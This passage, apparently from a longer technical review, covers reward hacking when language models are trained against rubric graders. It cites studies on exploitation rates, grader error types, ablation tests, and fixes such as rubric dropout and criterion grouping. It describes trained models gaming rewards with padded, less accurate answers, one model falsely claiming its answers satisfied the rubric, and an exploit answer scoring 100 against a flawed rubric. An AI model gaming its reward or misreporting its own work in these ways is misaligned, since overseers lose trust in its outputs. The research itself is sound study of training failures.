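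*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Systematic errors depend on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, so a model can learn to trigger them, which it can't do with random errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) summarizes experiments on tasks with checkable answers that support the distinction. In one, randomly flipping up to 15% of the rewards did little damage. In another, on arithmetic problems, systematically giving credit to wrong answers could make training collapse, and the damage depended on the pattern of errors, not their overall rate.

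*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that the model can find these errors through repeated rewards, without seeing the grader's prompt. According to the paper, false credit is also more dangerous than wrongly refused credit, because it gives a high reward to answers that don't do the task. For training, retained credit is therefore usually a more serious fault than an equal amount of spillover.

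### Training against a weak grader and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how this happens with rubrics. The team, at the data company Scale AI, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on medical and science questions. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak grader and once with a strong one, keeping the other training settings the same.

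They chose the graders by comparing candidates with a reference panel of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This table compares the two graders with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained model.

| Training grader | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly met, medicine | Wrongly met, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
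| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The panel never supplied any reward. Every 25 training steps, the training grader and the panel both marked the model's answers to 300 test questions in each subject. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous check, and calculated what they call the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = points for new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ points for all new credits

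If the grader newly credits criteria worth 50 points, and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 20 of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Late in training, most of what the model gained from the weak grader was credit that every panel member would have refused. Model size made little difference. When the team repeated the medical run with models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

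Part of the rise could come from how the rate is defined. It is the share of new credits that are wrong, so it goes up when there are fewer real improvements left to credit. If wrong credits stay at 40 per check while correct ones fall from 60 to 20, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. But the answers did get worse. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the score of the model trained with the weak medical grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The team ran each setup only once, so they can't say how much the scores vary between runs.

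The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. The panel's unanimous rejections scored 80.5 and 80.3 on macro-F1, nearly the same as the strong training grader's 80.2 and 80.1. Some of the 15% to 28% that the panel rejected under the strong grader may therefore be the panel's mistakes. The weak grader was clearly worse, at 76.3 and 74.5.

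### Which ablations would expose these errors?

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence on why the grader had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into six types. The last column gives an ankle edit that would test for each type.

| Error | Share of wrong credits | Ablation that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
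| Part of a compound criterion is missing | 32.9% | Cut the towel and keep the ice and the time |
| The answer only matches the topic | 21.1% | Replace the ice instruction with "Put something cold on the swelling now and then" |
| The grader infers content that the answer never states | 17.9% | Replace the warning about heat with "From the third day on, a warm bath can ease the stiffness" |
| A supporting reason, contrast or qualifier is missing | 16.6% | If the criterion also requires a reason for avoiding heat, cut the reason and keep the instruction |
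| The answer gives a related but different idea | 8.3% | Replace "prop it up on a pillow" with "keep your weight off it" |
| The answer lists too few items | 3.1% | Cut one of the two warning signs |

Deleting only whole instructions mainly tests for inferred content, which accounts for less than a fifth of these errors. A grader could have an excellent target flip rate on such a test and still have the faults that cause most of the other errors. Anyone testing a grader for use in training should therefore include partial removals and vaguer statements. To test for inferred content, they also need to decide beforehand whether implied advice counts.

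The percentages are shares of the errors, not error rates. Suppose 329 of 1,000 wrong credits involve a missing part and 179 involve inferred content. If the answers had left out part of a compound criterion 10,000 times but left content to inference only 200 times, the grader's error rates would be about 3% and 90%. Mahmoud and colleagues' data can't show which kind of error has the higher rate. An ablation test can, because the tester knows how many edits of each kind the grader was given.

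The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that checking rubrics is difficult in these particular ways for any model. But the mixes could also look alike because all the rubrics came from one collection and the same two models described and sorted every error.

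### Faults that the rubric never mentions

An ablation test takes the rubric as given. If an answer is bad in a way that no criterion covers, a grader that applies the rubric perfectly will still reward it.

Mahmoud and colleagues found this even with their strong grader. They had the panel compare the trained medical model's answers with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

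The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% covered errors or unwanted content. In response, the model's average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Criteria that reward content are also the ones ablation handles best, since the tester only has to delete that content. A grader could do very well on the test and still push a model towards long, less accurate answers.

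The rubric-free judges may have been somewhat hard on long answers. Under their prompt, a response that listed many items and got several wrong should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is sensible, but it favors the untrained model's style.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal and attributes it to how the reward is added up. In its medical experiments, training raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. The model's score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the answer not bury the referral in text.

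Under a weighted sum, a model that misses the most important advice can make up the points by meeting easier criteria. Telling a parent when to go to hospital may carry no more weight than reminding them about fluids, which takes no clinical judgment. A grader with a perfect target flip rate would correctly withhold the points for the missing hospital advice, but the model could still end up with a higher total score.

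The size of the measured decline depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured the 28-point fall, while a judge from the same family as the training grader measured a fall of 8 points. Without a rubric, two judges both preferred the untrained medical model, but in science one preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of decided comparisons and the other in 90.3%.

A rubric can also require the wrong thing. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence includes no prevention trials. One criterion in a generated rubric gave full credit for "0.0%". An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36. If a tester deleted the 0.0%, a grader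 applying the rubric correctly would withdraw the credit, so the ablation test wouldn't reveal the flaw in the rubric.

The attack succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics. These rates also depend heavily on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model and kept one set of rubrics, answers and scores fixed, the success rate ranged from 33.3% to 75.6%.

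### Answers unlike the ones the tester edited

An ablation test uses answers written before training, but training changes how the model writes. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed its answers satisfied the rubric when they lacked the required derivation or explanation. The grader often gave these answers high scores. When another model regraded answers containing such claims, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

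Ordinary answers don't make such claims, so editing them would not reveal this weakness. Testers can add a trick like this to the test only after someone has noticed it. For this one, they could delete the ice instruction and insert "This answer gives complete instructions for icing the ankle". A control edit would add the same sentence but keep the instruction.

Every ablation starts from an answer that experts agree meets the criterion, so a test on answers from a partly trained model excludes those that have already earned credit for missing content. The tester should therefore report the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that experts rejected when screening answers for the test. If that share grows during training, it is a direct sign of reward hacking, regardless of the target flip rate on the remaining answers.

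### Does a poor test result predict reward hacking?

No published study has measured a grader's target flip rates, trained a model against that grader, and checked whether the criteria with low rates were the ones the model exploited. A link between low flip rates and exploitation is plausible, and the experiments with weak and strong graders support it indirectly.

The edits in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are the closest attempt with rubrics. Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how much the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

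| Edit | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Meet a criterion only in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Mention only the topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by less than a point, or by two points compared with paraphrasing. The researchers recorded the total reward, not the verdict on the criterion that the advice had met, so this was not quite an ablation test, in which such a small loss would be alarming. The medical rubrics had roughly 30 criteria each. If these carried similar weight, each was worth about three points, so even a perfect grader could deduct only about three for deleting advice that met a single criterion. The small loss may mean that the grader still gave credit for the deleted advice,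 that the criterion had a low weight, or that the rubric never required the advice.

The study also tried two edits in each of four domains. One edit named a specific item, as above, and the other added correct, relevant material that no criterion required. The table compares the results with what happened after training. In the table, appropriateness is a score on four general criteria, such as whether the answer deals with the main request first.

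| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance | Change in appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

Medicine had the most exploitable reward and the worst decline, but the pattern is much weaker in the other domains. Science had the second-largest decline even though its reward increased the least under both edits. Writing improved, although adding substance raised its reward considerably. With only four domains, whose rubrics also differ in form, these edits are better for explaining the medical result than for predicting other results.

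Research on code offers a better design. Before training, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured where each programming task's automatic tests accepted wrong programs, then compared those measurements with what happened during training. A rubric version would record the target flip rate for every criterion and every kind of edit, train a model, and then have experts count how often each criterion was wrongly credited. This would require several training runs but no new methods.

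### Using the results before training

A team that finds a criterion with a low target flip rate must decide what to do before it has evidence of harm.

Dropping the criterion stops training from rewarding the trick, but also from rewarding the real content. That may be acceptable for a criterion like "is well organized" but not for one about warning signs that need a doctor. The model can also keep earning credit for the same trick if the rubric contains a similar criterion.

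In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so they didn't need to know which criteria were faulty. When they trained their largest model without dropout, the stronger judge's score on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. Over the last third of training, the stronger judge's average score was 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with half the criteria removed. On science questions, the averages were 50.4% and 57.4%. Dropping similar criteria together worked better still. If two duplicates each have a 50% chance of removal, both disappear 25% of the time when they are dropped independently and 50% of the time when they are dropped as a block.

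Rewriting is the best option when the criterion itself is loose. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that ambiguous criteria make the reward noisy, and that criteria tied to surface features reward phrasing over meaning. Its rubric writers read several answers and restate what the user wants before writing any criteria. They also avoid splitting criteria too finely, because partial credit can go to answers that are confidently wrong. If "for 15 to 20 minutes" were its own criterion, an answer that recommended a heat pack for 15 to 20 minutes might earn the point. Repairing a rubric before training, as *RubricArmor* does, fixes faulty criteria that methods acting during training leave in place. After any rewrite, the team has to repeat the ablations, because the old flip rate was measured on the old wording.

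If the grader's errors are random, the team can restore the average penalty for omitting the ice to 0.25 by raising the criterion from 5 points to 7.5, since 0.75 × 7.5 ÷ 22.5 = 0.25. If the errors are systematic, an answer that omits the ice but includes a vague sentence the grader accepts in its place now gets a third of the total reward for that sentence, up from a quarter.

The available evidence on reweighting is discouraging, although neither of the two studies set its weights from ablation results. Yang and colleagues tried an existing method that gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary most between answers. The stronger judge's score was 27.0% with this method and 28.2% with ordinary training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving no weight to duplicate and formatting criteria resulted in an appropriateness score of 25.3,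 compared with 26.0 for the original weights.

Grouping criteria, so that a group counted only if all its criteria held, had a larger effect. Appropriateness rose to 34.9 with the criteria's wording unchanged, and to 36.8 after the researchers rewrote each group and added conditions that void it. Both are still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping also increases the penalty for an omission. If the ice belongs to a group worth 15 of 20 points, omitting it lowers the reward by 0.75 when the grader notices, or by 0.56 on average at a 75% flip rate. But every group is a compound criterion, and the most common error in Mahmoud and colleagues' data was giving full credit to a compound criterion with a part missing. The flip rate may fall after grouping, so the team should test the grader on the grouped rubric.

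Repeated grading takes fewer resources than ablation, but it finds different bad criteria. *RAR^2* (2026) takes several verdicts for each criterion, estimates how reliable they are, and leaves unreliable criteria out of the reward. This removes noise, but it would keep a criterion for which the grader gives the same wrong credit every time, which is the kind a model can learn to exploit.

If many criteria fail the test, the problem is more likely to be the grader, and the team should replace it or change its prompt. Paying for the most capable model may not be necessary. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter grader produced training results competitive with those from a 235-billion-parameter grader and a leading commercial model. The commercial model also rewarded longer answers. According to the study, the important factors were how reliably the grader applied the rubric and how well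 it told answers apart.

A target flip rate doesn't measure that second quality. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared met-or-not-met verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, ratings were less accurate in all four settings tested, yet the models trained on them scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Finer ratings produce fewer ties, and a group of answers with identical rewards gives GRPO no training signal. Many of the differences were small, and the final scores also came from rubrics, so they could miss the faults described above. Still, a team choosing between two graders with similar flip rates should check how often each gives a whole group the same reward.

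The test is also worth repeating during training, on new answers from the current model. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a low-compute way to decide when. They have the model in training write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As the model improves, it should come to write such answers without the rubric, and the gap between the two probabilities should shrink. Under the weak graders, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The training grader's own scores kept rising until near the end, so they gave no such warning. The gap can't identify the criterion at fault, but a team can use it to decide when to pause and run new ablations.
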